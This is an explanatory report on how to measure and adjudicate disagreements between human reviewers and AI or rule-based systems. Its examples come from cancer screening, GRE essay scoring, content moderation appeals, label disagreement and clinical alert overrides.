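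Choosing a checker from a different developer does not solve this problem. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On a second measure it rose slightly. Better models alone do not solve the problem either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as their capabilities improved.

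A human reviewer may be a more independent check than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of three language models, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is only indirect evidence, because neither figure compares a person with a model. A reviewer who has seen the model's answer is also less independent than one who hasn't.

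### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many studies report an agreement score instead of error rates. The simplest is the percentage of cases with the same answer, which is 96% in the hospital example. But two judges who say "no" to almost everything will often agree even if they barely look at the cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that would occur if each judge kept to their usual proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

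Suppose the reviewers and the model disagree on 400 of the 10,000 cases, so their agreement rate is 0.96. If each says "yes" to half of the cases, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.96 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.92. If each says "yes" to only 3%, chance agreement is about 0.94 and kappa falls to 0.31. The low score is informative, because the two sides then agree on a "yes" in only 100 cases and split on 400. But a hospital with few positive cases can get a lower kappa than one with many, even if its reviewers and model are just as good.

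In the FDA example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 97.5%, even though both tests are exactly as accurate as before. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, falls from 0.87 to 0.81. At the extreme, if both judges say "no" every time, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined. *Exposía* (2026), a study of the grading of student research proposals and peer reviews, describes chance-corrected scores that were undefined or negative despite high raw agreement.

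Switching to another coefficient does not remove the difficulty. When Gun counted thresholds found in attached debt contracts, kappa rose for every pair of models and the alternative Gwet's AC1 fell for every pair, although the disagreement rates barely changed. A report is easier to interpret if it gives the full two-by-two table, so readers can calculate agreement on positives and negatives separately.

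Chance-corrected agreement coefficients such as kappa do not measure correctness. If a reviewer and a model made exactly the same errors, kappa would be 1. People can also agree closely while getting facts wrong. *Quality Action Assurance* (2026), a study of how examiners graded medical students in virtual-reality exams, reports chance-corrected agreement of about 0.65 to 0.86, yet 73 of 120 transcripts of the examiners' spoken reasoning contained at least one error.

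### Estimating error without reference answers

Reference answers are expensive, so statisticians have tried to estimate error rates from reviewers' and models' answers alone. One reviewer and one model answering a yes-or-no question leave five unknowns: the share of cases that are truly positive, and each side's *sensitivity* (the share of true positives it marks positive) and *specificity* (the share of true negatives it marks negative). The two-by-two table of their answers supplies only three independent counts, because the fourth follows from the total. An ordinary disagreement log therefore does not contain enough information to estimate all five.

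Hui and Walter found a way round this in 1980 by adding a second population. Two groups of cases supply six counts, and the extra group adds only one unknown, its own share of positives, so there are six unknowns as well. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the conditions. The disease must be more common in one population than the other, and each test must perform equally well in both. The tests must also be *conditionally independent*, meaning that among animals with the same true status, one test's result says nothing about the other's. If *p* is the share of infected animals, the probability that both tests are positive is then

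Se₁Se₂*p* + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − *p*)

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

Conditional independence is the dangerous assumption. Imagine two clinics in which 10% and 40% of patients have a tumour. The radiologist and the model both miss the same faint 20% of tumours, find the rest, and raise no false alarms. They never disagree, and both flag 8% of patients at one clinic and 32% at the other. The method would estimate that neither makes errors and that only 8% and 32% of patients have tumours.

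In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the error rates of several judges, originally doctors, who assess the same cases. *Cohort Organized Learning* (2026) adapts the method and describes its first steps. The procedure averages the judges' answers to get a provisional probability of each answer in each case, then uses these probabilities to estimate how common each answer is. It then estimates how often each judge departs from the provisional answers, gives more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats until the estimates settle. With yes-or-no answers and one population, it needs at least three judges. It normally assumes conditional independence, meaning that judges' errors are unrelated once the true answer is given, so it tends to treat a shared error as the truth.

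Gun tried the method on the four models that searched company filings. The method estimated a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that a filing contained a threshold if all four models had marked it negative. But reading the filings put the chance at about 1 in 20.

Some newer methods allow for dependence between judges, but the analyst then has to know which ones are dependent and how. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that dependence is common because tests often work in similar ways or all do worse on mild disease. The FDA warns that different such models can fit the same data equally well but produce very different accuracy estimates, and it recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. These estimates can help a hospital decide where to look for errors, but they are a poor substitute for checking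 cases.

### Logical checks between judges

A more cautious approach rules out what is impossible instead of making an estimate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree cannot both be completely correct. The *d*/2 bound extends this to lower standards. If a hospital's reviewers and its model are each right at least 99% of the time, as the hospital requires, they can disagree on at most 2% of cases. A 4% disagreement rate therefore proves that at least one has failed the standard, even before anyone adjudicates a case.

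Corrada-Emmanuel calls this kind of warning a "no-knowledge alarm" and extends it to accuracy on each answer option. A program goes through every possible tally of the unknown answer key, such as eight wins for one chatbot, nine for the other and eight ties. For each tally, it works out how many answers each judge could have got right. If no tally allows every judge to meet the standard, the alarm goes off.

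*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) demonstrates this on 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by a panel of people. It concludes that the two graders could not both have been more than 50% accurate on every option. This appears to be a mistake, because an answer key with 6 wins for the first chatbot, 14 for the second and 5 ties fits both sets of grades and makes each grader at least 60% accurate on every option. The general method does not depend on this example, but anyone using the example should recheck the calculation.

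Even a correctly calculated alarm does not show which judge is wrong, and it may mean that the question has no single right answer. It also misses cases where judges agree on a wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues partly address this by showing each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, which can be detected without an answer key.

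The count of such cases is a guaranteed minimum for the number of false statements both models accept. In one illustration, two models accept the same false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also accept the true one. The check finds the six contradictions but misses the other four, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one is consistent. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", the check detected between 30% and 78% of shared false acceptances.

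### Outcomes that nobody observes

A decision can prevent the real-world outcome that would seem to be the best reference answer. For example, a rejected loan applicant cannot default. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that judges face the same problem with bail, because a defendant held in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime while on release. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

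It affects disagreements unevenly. Suppose a bank's model recommends a decision on 1,000 applicants and a loan officer makes the final one.

| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model approves** | 700: outcomes known | 40: outcomes unknown |
| **Model rejects** | 60: 48 repay, 12 default | 200: outcomes unknown |

Among the 60 applicants whom the officer approved against the model's advice, the model was wrong about 48 and the officer about 12. These cases alone can't establish that the model is the worse judge, because nobody knows whether the 40 applicants whom only the officer rejected would have repaid. If all 40 would have defaulted, the model was wrong in 88 disagreements and the officer in 12. If all 40 would have repaid, the model was wrong in 48 and the officer in 52. With selective labels, even *m* − *h* is therefore unknown, though it is the one comparison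 that adjudication normally settles. The 200 applicants whom both rejected may also include good borrowers, and those shared errors are never discovered.

The bank cannot safely assume that rejected applicants resemble approved ones with the same credit score, because the officer may have seen information missing from the model's data, such as a letter about a new job. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. Without further assumptions, the data may support only a range of possible results, as with the 40 applicants above.

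One partial remedy uses differences between decision-makers, a strategy that *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) traces to earlier research. If the bank assigns applications to officers at random, strict and lenient officers see similar applicants. The bank can then get some idea of how the applicants rejected by strict officers would have done by looking at the lenient officers' extra approvals. It still learns nothing about applicants whom every officer would reject. It could approve a small random sample of them, though some of those loans would go bad.

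Medicine often rules out that kind of experiment. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered, so researchers must rely on expert opinion or assumptions. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that models built on different, equally defensible assumptions performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, but could make drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown.

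## Deciding who was right, and when the rule is at fault

When no real-world outcome will show in time whether the reviewer or the model was right, or none will show it at all, someone has to decide between them. Whoever sets up the adjudication must settle which cases to send forward, who decides them, what that person may see and how to record the result.

### How an adjudication runs

In British and European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so hospitals needed ways to settle disagreements before they had AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that added software to this arrangement. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If either found the mammogram suspicious, the case went to a meeting of both readers and a programme director. Cases with a software risk score of 10 also went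 to the meeting, where the radiologists could see the software's findings.

This rule sends forward cases that both radiologists found suspicious and cases on which they differed. Discussing the agreed cases can be worthwhile because two readers can raise the same false alarm. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting* (2022), Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues reported an audit of a weekly meeting at a hospital in Bath that worked this way without AI. Over 18 months, the doctors discussed 395 patients. They called back 212 for tests, 51 of whom had cancer, and discharged the other 183 or returned them to routine screening. Cancers that every reader called normal never reach such a meeting.

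Joint decisions can be better than either reader's own. *Screening mammography* covers 54,808 women whose mammograms were read twice and then judged by consensus. The consensus found cancer in 0.78% of the women, compared with 0.68% and 0.63% for the separate readings. It gave false alarms for 2.35%, about the same as the better reading.

In the third-reader study, two of the three people at the meeting had already given an answer. They knew the case well, but they also had an opinion to defend. A radiologist who had not read the mammogram would be more independent, but this would require another reading.

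An adjudicator who knows which answer came from the machine may trust it too much or dismiss it too quickly. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines this by having AI do some of the first readings and telling the second reader whether a colleague or the AI had gone first. A hospital can hide the source by labelling the answers A and B in random order, but a confidence score or a neatly drawn box would reveal which one came from the software, so it is more practical to have the adjudicator make a blind judgement first.

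Old records are a poor guide to how adjudicators will treat a new AI system. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing the second radiologist with AI on 275,900 mammograms. Where the AI disagreed with the first radiologist, the researchers used the historical arbitration decision or, if there was none, the second radiologist's opinion. Those radiologists had never seen the AI's answer, so nobody knows whether seeing it would have changed their minds.

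The adjudicator's decision goes into a new linked entry, as a late biopsy result does. The entry needs the adjudicator's identifier, the evidence they saw and the version of the rule they applied. It should also allow "cannot tell" and "both acceptable", since an adjudicator who must choose between the reviewer and the AI will do so even when the evidence doesn't support a choice.

The record should also show whether an answer came from an opinion or an outcome. The third-reader study counted a case as negative if tests found no cancer or if nobody recommended further tests. If the meeting wrongly dismissed a tumour, its decision could therefore become the reference answer and be counted as correct.

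| Who or what decides | Cost | Delay | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Third reader** | One more reading per case | Usually short | One person's habits, and the pull of any answer they have already seen |
| **Panel** | Several specialists' time | Until the next meeting | Deference to senior members, and loyalty to earlier answers |
| **Appeal** | Depends on how many people complain | Often weeks or months | Covers only decisions that someone contests |
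| **Later outcome** | Low if the result arrives anyway, high if it needs special follow-up | Weeks for a biopsy, years for some loans | Missing for many cases, and the decision can change the outcome |

An organisation can use more than one of these on the same case. A third reader can decide today whether a patient needs a biopsy, and the biopsy can later show whether the third reader was right.

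### A threshold written down in advance

The clearest formal rule comes from essay scoring. ETS built it for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) calls it the "check score" model. A person and the e-rater program each score the essay, but only human scores count toward the result. If the two scores agree, the person's score stands. If they differ, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If those differ by more than a point, a third person reads it.

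According to the chapters on e-rater in the same volume, a second person scores the essay unless the first person's score and the machine's agree exactly. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, reported that the rule as of 2015 allowed a margin of half a point. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a machine score between 3.5 and 4.5 rounds to 4.

*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2014) explains that the second human reader looks for signs that fatigue affected the original score or that something in the essay misled the program. The paper also reports a test on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The researchers used the score from one sitting, based on at least four human readings, as the reference and tried to predict it from the other sitting.

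| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point of the reference |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person and e-rater, combined | 77.7% |

The check therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that a second reader would have, without a second reading of every essay. None of the methods comes close to 100%, partly because people write better on some days than on others.

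The rule produces a fair score without establishing who was right. Suppose the first reader gives an essay a 4, then e-rater and the second reader both give it a 5. The essay's final score is 4.5, which none of them gave. An auditor who wants to know which readers are too harsh needs all three scores.

A check-score rule can also work with a poor model. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased e-rater to imitate training on weaker test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, yet the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring, probably because the worse model brought in more human readers. With such a model, ETS would have needed extra readings but would not have given more wrong scores.

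Sending individual essays to another person does not fix a recurring fault. In the same ETS volume, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali report that on one type of question, e-rater gave essays from mainland China an average score of 3.74, while human readers gave them 3.29. Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that some test takers had memorised long passages of generic, grammatical text, which human readers had learned to mark down but e-rater could not recognise. ETS developed separate software to find essays with very similar text.

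The check-score rule has probably been out of use for some years. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) argued for replacing it with a rule that combines the human and machine scores. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* describes such a rule, in which the two scores are averaged if they "closely agree" and a second person scores the essay if they don't. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) says only that the evaluation includes an e-rater score. Neither its scoring section nor ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* gives a threshold. The GRE has also had one essay instead of two since September 2023, so results from the older test may not apply to the current one.

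### Rewriting the rule in content moderation

Human essay readers and e-rater work from a settled scoring guide. In content moderation, where people and software decide which posts break a platform's rules, the wording of the rule often needs to change. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) described a procedure for finding problems in the wording.

Policy experts wrote a rule and labelled a small set of examples, which OpenAI called a "golden set". GPT-4 then labelled the same examples from the written rule, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts could ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the rule and clarify the text. GPT-4 then relabelled the examples, and the cycle continued until the experts were satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours.

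Suppose a rule bans "instructions for making weapons". The experts allow a museum's account of how craftsmen made muskets, but the model marks it as a violation. Retraining the model would be a mistake if the rule has no exception for history. The experts can add one instead, which will also help human moderators who had been guessing.

The procedure has some weaknesses. A model's explanation of its label may not describe how it reached the label, so the experts should treat it as a clue to a possible misreading. Repeated edits can fit the wording to a few familiar examples, and only fresh examples will show whether the new rule is clearer in general. Like any comparison of two answers, the procedure also misses cases where both are wrong in the same way.

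GPT-4's labels were not good enough to replace the experts. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, OpenAI found that the model matched lightly trained moderators, but well-trained ones did better in every area tested. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but reviewers can treat a disagreement as a possible fault in the rule whichever model they use.

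### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, many second reviews now start with a user's appeal. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain each moderation decision and offer a complaint procedure. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than national or EU law. If appeals show that a rule is unclear, the platform can therefore usually rewrite it without waiting for a legislature.

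These totals do not separate decisions by software from decisions by people. A reversal is evidence about an AI model only if the platform recorded that the model made the original decision and which version of the model it used.

Users can also take a case to an outside dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre checks whether a platform followed its own policies. It made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. In nearly 3,000 of them its staff could examine the disputed content, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of those cases. The rate was 52% when the platform had removed a post and 63% when it had left one up.

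People choose which decisions to contest, so a reversal rate of 59% does not mean that platforms get 59% of their decisions wrong. A platform might make 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 300 people appeal wrong decisions, 200 appeal correct ones, and every appeal is decided correctly, the platform will reverse 60% of the appealed decisions. Its error rate across all decisions will be 1%, and 700 of its mistakes will go undetected.

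The reversal rate also depends on the mix of complaints. Three organisations that focus on hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases the centre examined, over a third of the total. The centre's staff disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases where the platform had left up a post reported as hate speech. Without those cases, the reversal rate for posts left up would fall from 63% to 48%. A campaign group that submits its clearest examples is using the system properly, but its cases are weak evidence about posts in general.

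Missing evidence also distorts the figures. In 7,378 cases, mostly account suspensions, Appeals Centre Europe did not receive the content from the platform and decided for the user by default. Counting those as platform errors would raise the overall reversal rate to 88%, even though the centre had not judged whether the platform was right. Records need a separate code for decisions made by default because evidence was missing.

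Appeals can still show where to look for moderation failures. The digital-safety group digiQ submitted posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others, and the centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases it examined. Most of these posts had either passed the platforms' automated filters or not been assessed. The filters may need better Slovak data, and the unassessed posts need to be checked by a person or an automated system. To measure how common such failures are, a platform would have to review a random sample of its Slovak posts, including those nobody reported.

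The centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. Of more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' complaints, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The platforms had rejected the others or not replied. An appeal record should therefore store the dispute body's decision separately from what the platform finally did.

### When there is no single right answer

Some disagreements remain after any number of appeals because people hold different views. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts. *Watch Your Language* (2024) reports 64% accuracy for GPT-3.5 on the median Reddit forum it tested, but some of the apparent errors may be cases where another moderator would have agreed with the model.

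Gordon and colleagues tried to separate carelessness from settled opinion. They define a labeller's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times with no memory of their earlier answers. They treat any other answer as noise, such as a slip or a passing change of mind, and estimate the amount of noise from items that the same person labelled twice.

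Let *p* be the chance that a label differs from the person's primary label. On a yes-or-no question, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers departs from it. The rate of self-contradiction *r* is therefore

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = [1 − √(1 − 2*r*)] / 2

In one group of online comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* was about 18%. Suppose six of ten people call a comment in this group toxic and four do not. Removing the estimated noise changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, so about a third of people would still hold the settled opinion that the comment is not toxic.

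The correction greatly lowers a model's measured performance when people disagree about the labels. The researchers used a large public set of comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and a score called ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best published model scored 0.95 against the majority's labels. When each person's estimated primary label counted as correct for that person, even a hypothetical model that always gave the majority's answer scored 0.73. The hypothetical model was still 99.7% accurate at choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a task with little real dispute.

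Asking twice has limits. Someone who misunderstands the rule in the same way both times will seem to hold a stable opinion, and a person who changes their answer might be content with either decision. The labellers may also differ from the people the model's decisions affect. The method measures consistency, so an adjudicator still has to find out whether a consistent answer comes from the rule, a misreading of it or different values.

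Treating the majority's answer as correct can erase informed dissent. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein point out that the group a statement targets may be a small fraction of the people labelling it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites interviews in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise. It argues that a labeller whose answers are far from the average may belong to the affected community and understand the context better, in which case the average is the biased answer. A panel drawn from the same majority would repeat the problem.

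In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose choosing openly whose judgement should count. Their system learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, such as half women and half men, and the system repeatedly draws matching labellers and combines their predicted votes. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original labelling had implicitly used.

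The 14% shows that the choice of judges matters, but not that the new answers were better. A predicted vote may also misrepresent the person it stands for, and whoever chooses the jury has a lot of power over the result. Still, a majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, and nobody has to defend that choice.

A platform must make one decision about each post, as Gordon and colleagues accept. Users also need to know in advance what the rule forbids, and moderators need to apply it equally to everyone. These practical needs are the strongest objection to all this, but a platform can meet them by enforcing one answer while keeping the individual votes. It can ask moderators whether a post breaks the written rule and separately ask policymakers whether the rule is right. A moderator who applies the rule correctly while disagreeing with it has not made an error, and neither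 has one who reads an ambiguous sentence differently from the majority.

Clearer wording will settle only some of these cases. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which giving labellers a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. If careful people still disagree after the rule is rewritten, the organisation has to decide whose judgement the rule will follow and explain that choice.

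### Sorting the disagreements

Before blaming anyone, an adjudicator should check what information each side had. A reasonable judgement can look careless to someone who has the later scan or the whole conversation. The adjudicator should then check whether several experts, given the same information and rule, agree with each other. If they do, the adjudicator can compare their answer with the model's and the reviewer's.

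| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Model fault** | Experts agree with the reviewer, and the model makes the same error on similar cases | Retrain the model or change its threshold; until it passes a new test, send such cases to a person |
| **Reviewer fault** | Experts agree with the model, and the reviewer had the same information as they did | Correct the decision; offer training or reduce the workload; investigate if the pattern continues |
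| **Unclear rule** | Careful experts disagree, and each can defend their answer from the wording | Rewrite the rule, add examples and judge the disputed cases again; if the split remains, decide openly whose judgement governs and keep the votes |
| **Missing information** | The answer changes when the adjudicator sees an old scan, a current medication list or the rest of a conversation | Give the reviewer and the model that information before they judge; do not count the case as an error of reasoning |

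## Finding model faults from overrides

A faulty model tends to repeat its mistake on similar cases, so a fault is easier to find in a group of overrides than in a single one. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. Doctors there kept overriding an alert about patients on digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The alert was meant for patients whose potassium was below 3.0 or who had gone 90 days without a test. One doctor commented, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", using the chemical symbol for potassium. Staff found that the alert also appeared when the potassium field held a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which marks a damaged blood sample. They changed the rule, and alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

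To get from overrides to a repair like this, staff group the overrides, rank the groups, read a sample from the highest-ranked ones, reproduce the fault, fix it and check that it is gone.

### Grouping the overrides

Alerts that follow written rules are easy to group, because the log records which rule produced each one. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt users at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023.

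A language model or an image classifier has no list of rules, so staff have to choose how to group the overrides. Useful groupings are by type of input, site, reviewer's role and model version. For example, if doctors mostly override a cholesterol-screening reminder when the patient is in a hospice, the reminder probably needs an exclusion for hospice patients. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* proposes using software to find such missing exclusions, because people can compare only a few variables at a time.

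A rating can depend as much on the reviewer's role as on the model's answer. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model system that answers clinicians' questions about patient records. In cardiology, physicians gave a thumbs-down to 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners gave one to 1 of 40. Physicians complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker, whereas nurse practitioners may have needed only a general summary.

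Suppose a hospital has ratings of an old model version from 10 physicians and 40 nurse practitioners, and ratings of a new version from 40 physicians and 10 nurse practitioners. If each role rejected at the same rate as in the cardiology department, the overall rejection rate would rise from 20% to about 73% even if the two versions were equally good. Comparing the versions separately for each role avoids mistaking a change in reviewers for a change in the model.

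Ratings are also a weaker signal than overrides because clinicians can ignore the rating buttons. They rated only 1.6% of the 74,729 interactions that Unell and colleagues collected, and registered nurses gave ratings much more often than residents. With so few ratings spread over so many groups, some groups will have high rejection rates by chance, so a high rate is only a reason to read the cases.

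### Ranking alerts by their comments

Aaron and colleagues tested whether override comments could reveal faulty alerts. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules at Partners produced at least one alert, and 120 of these had at least ten comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer compared up to 50 comments (4,868 in total) with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it produced at least one alert that contradicted its stated logic. It counted as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. One improvable rule prompted doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients who used it only as eye drops. A second reviewer assessed the findings for every rule.

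Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were judged broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound. The 75 rules with a malfunction made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all 282. The true share could be higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer comments. But a single misfire was enough to make a rule "broken", so the 26.6% may include rules that were still useful.

Aaron and colleagues then tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that the malfunctioning ones would come first:

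- **Comment frequency:** the share of a rule's alerts that received any comment.
- **Irritated words:** the share of a rule's comments that contained a word, phrase or punctuation mark from a hand-made list of signs of annoyance.
- **Naive Bayes:** the share of a rule's comments that a simple statistical program marked as worth investigating. The program learned which words to look for from ten comments per rule that a researcher had labelled.

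The table shows how many of the highest-ranked rules had a malfunction. The last column gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a malfunctioning rule ranks above a sound one.

| Ranking method | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comment frequency** | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| **Irritated words** | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| **Naive Bayes** | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| **Random order, on average** | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |

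Comment frequency identified faulty alerts no better than chance over the whole list, and worse than chance at the top. Many override comments are notes about the patient, so an alert can receive many of them without being faulty.

The other two rankings did well, but the test favoured them. The reviewers found malfunctions by following up comments that suggested a problem, and both rankings rely on comments of that kind. The reviewers and the rankings could both have missed a broken rule that drew only bland comments. The approach also depends on users writing meaningful comments, which they seldom did at the Saudi hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied.

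Partners dropped Naive Bayes, which found only one more malfunction in its top 20 than the word list did and required someone to label about 1,200 comments first. The comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read all of them in a daily email that highlighted the ones that sounded irritated.

Language models can now sort comments without labelled examples. In *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and two physicians summarised the reasons for overriding eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians left 85,886 comments in a year. Five experts, who did not know who or what had written each summary, rated GPT-4's about as clear and accurate as the physicians' and more complete (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5). The study did not test whether the summaries helped anyone find a fault. A summary of common reasons could omit the one comment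 that explains a fault, so staff should still be able to search the originals.

### Reproducing and repairing the fault

A comment can suggest a fault, but someone has to reproduce the problem to confirm it. If the system uses a written rule, a technician can rerun the rule on the same patient data and see which condition triggered it. A language model may answer differently each time, so the technician needs the exact input, instructions and model version, and may have to run the case several times.

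Overrides sometimes rise without any error in the software. One of the Mayo Clinic's alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. In April 2023, staff began overriding it much more often, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in the logic and no recent change to the alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues then interviewed clinical staff and learned that the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time. In addition, the alert's designers had intended it for infection-control administrators, but a later change showed it to bedside nurses, who thought the task was outside their job. The researchers recommended showing it silently and only to the administrators.

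A panel of more than thirty specialists reviewed the eight heavily overridden alerts whose numbers had stayed steady. For four of them, the main issue was regulation, because the clinic used the alerts to meet legal or accreditation requirements. Another alert, which staff overrode 99% of the time, asked doctors to verify a patient's list of home medicines. It needed better timing because it appeared if doctors opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

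After a repair, staff should rerun the cases that went wrong along with some that the model got right, because the repair may also remove correct outputs. The number of alerts is a poor test of a repair by itself. According to Aaron and colleagues, the repaired digoxin alert appears only when there is a numeric potassium value below 3.0. The original was also meant to catch patients with no recent test, so some of the 503 alerts a week that disappeared may have been useful. When staff excluded eye drops from the cyclosporine alert, the number of alerts did not fall significantly, perhaps because eye drops had caused only a few of them.

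Repaired systems can break again. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar faults recurring across organisations. Common causes were changes to medical codes, software upgrades and moves from one computing environment to another. It is worth rerunning the test cases after any of these changes.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers can also override a correct alert many times. In the Boston study of drug interactions, Slight and colleagues judged about a third of the 496 sampled overrides inappropriate. Twenty-five of the 496 involved the risky combination of sildenafil and tamsulosin. Overriding that alert was a mistake under the study's criteria, but anyone ranking drug pairs by number of overrides would find this pair near the top and might switch the alert off.

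*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug-allergy alerts, between 63.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, but for drug interactions the range was 0% to 95%. Some of this variation probably arises because each study set its own criteria for appropriateness. Still, an override of an allergy alert is fairly good evidence against the alert, while an override of an interaction alert is hard to interpret until someone reads the chart. A high override rate is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate a model, although the FDIC advises banks that it often means the model needs revision.

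### Language-model advice at Penda Health

The medication alerts in these studies came from older systems that follow written rules. Some of the best recent evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what clinicians typed during a visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

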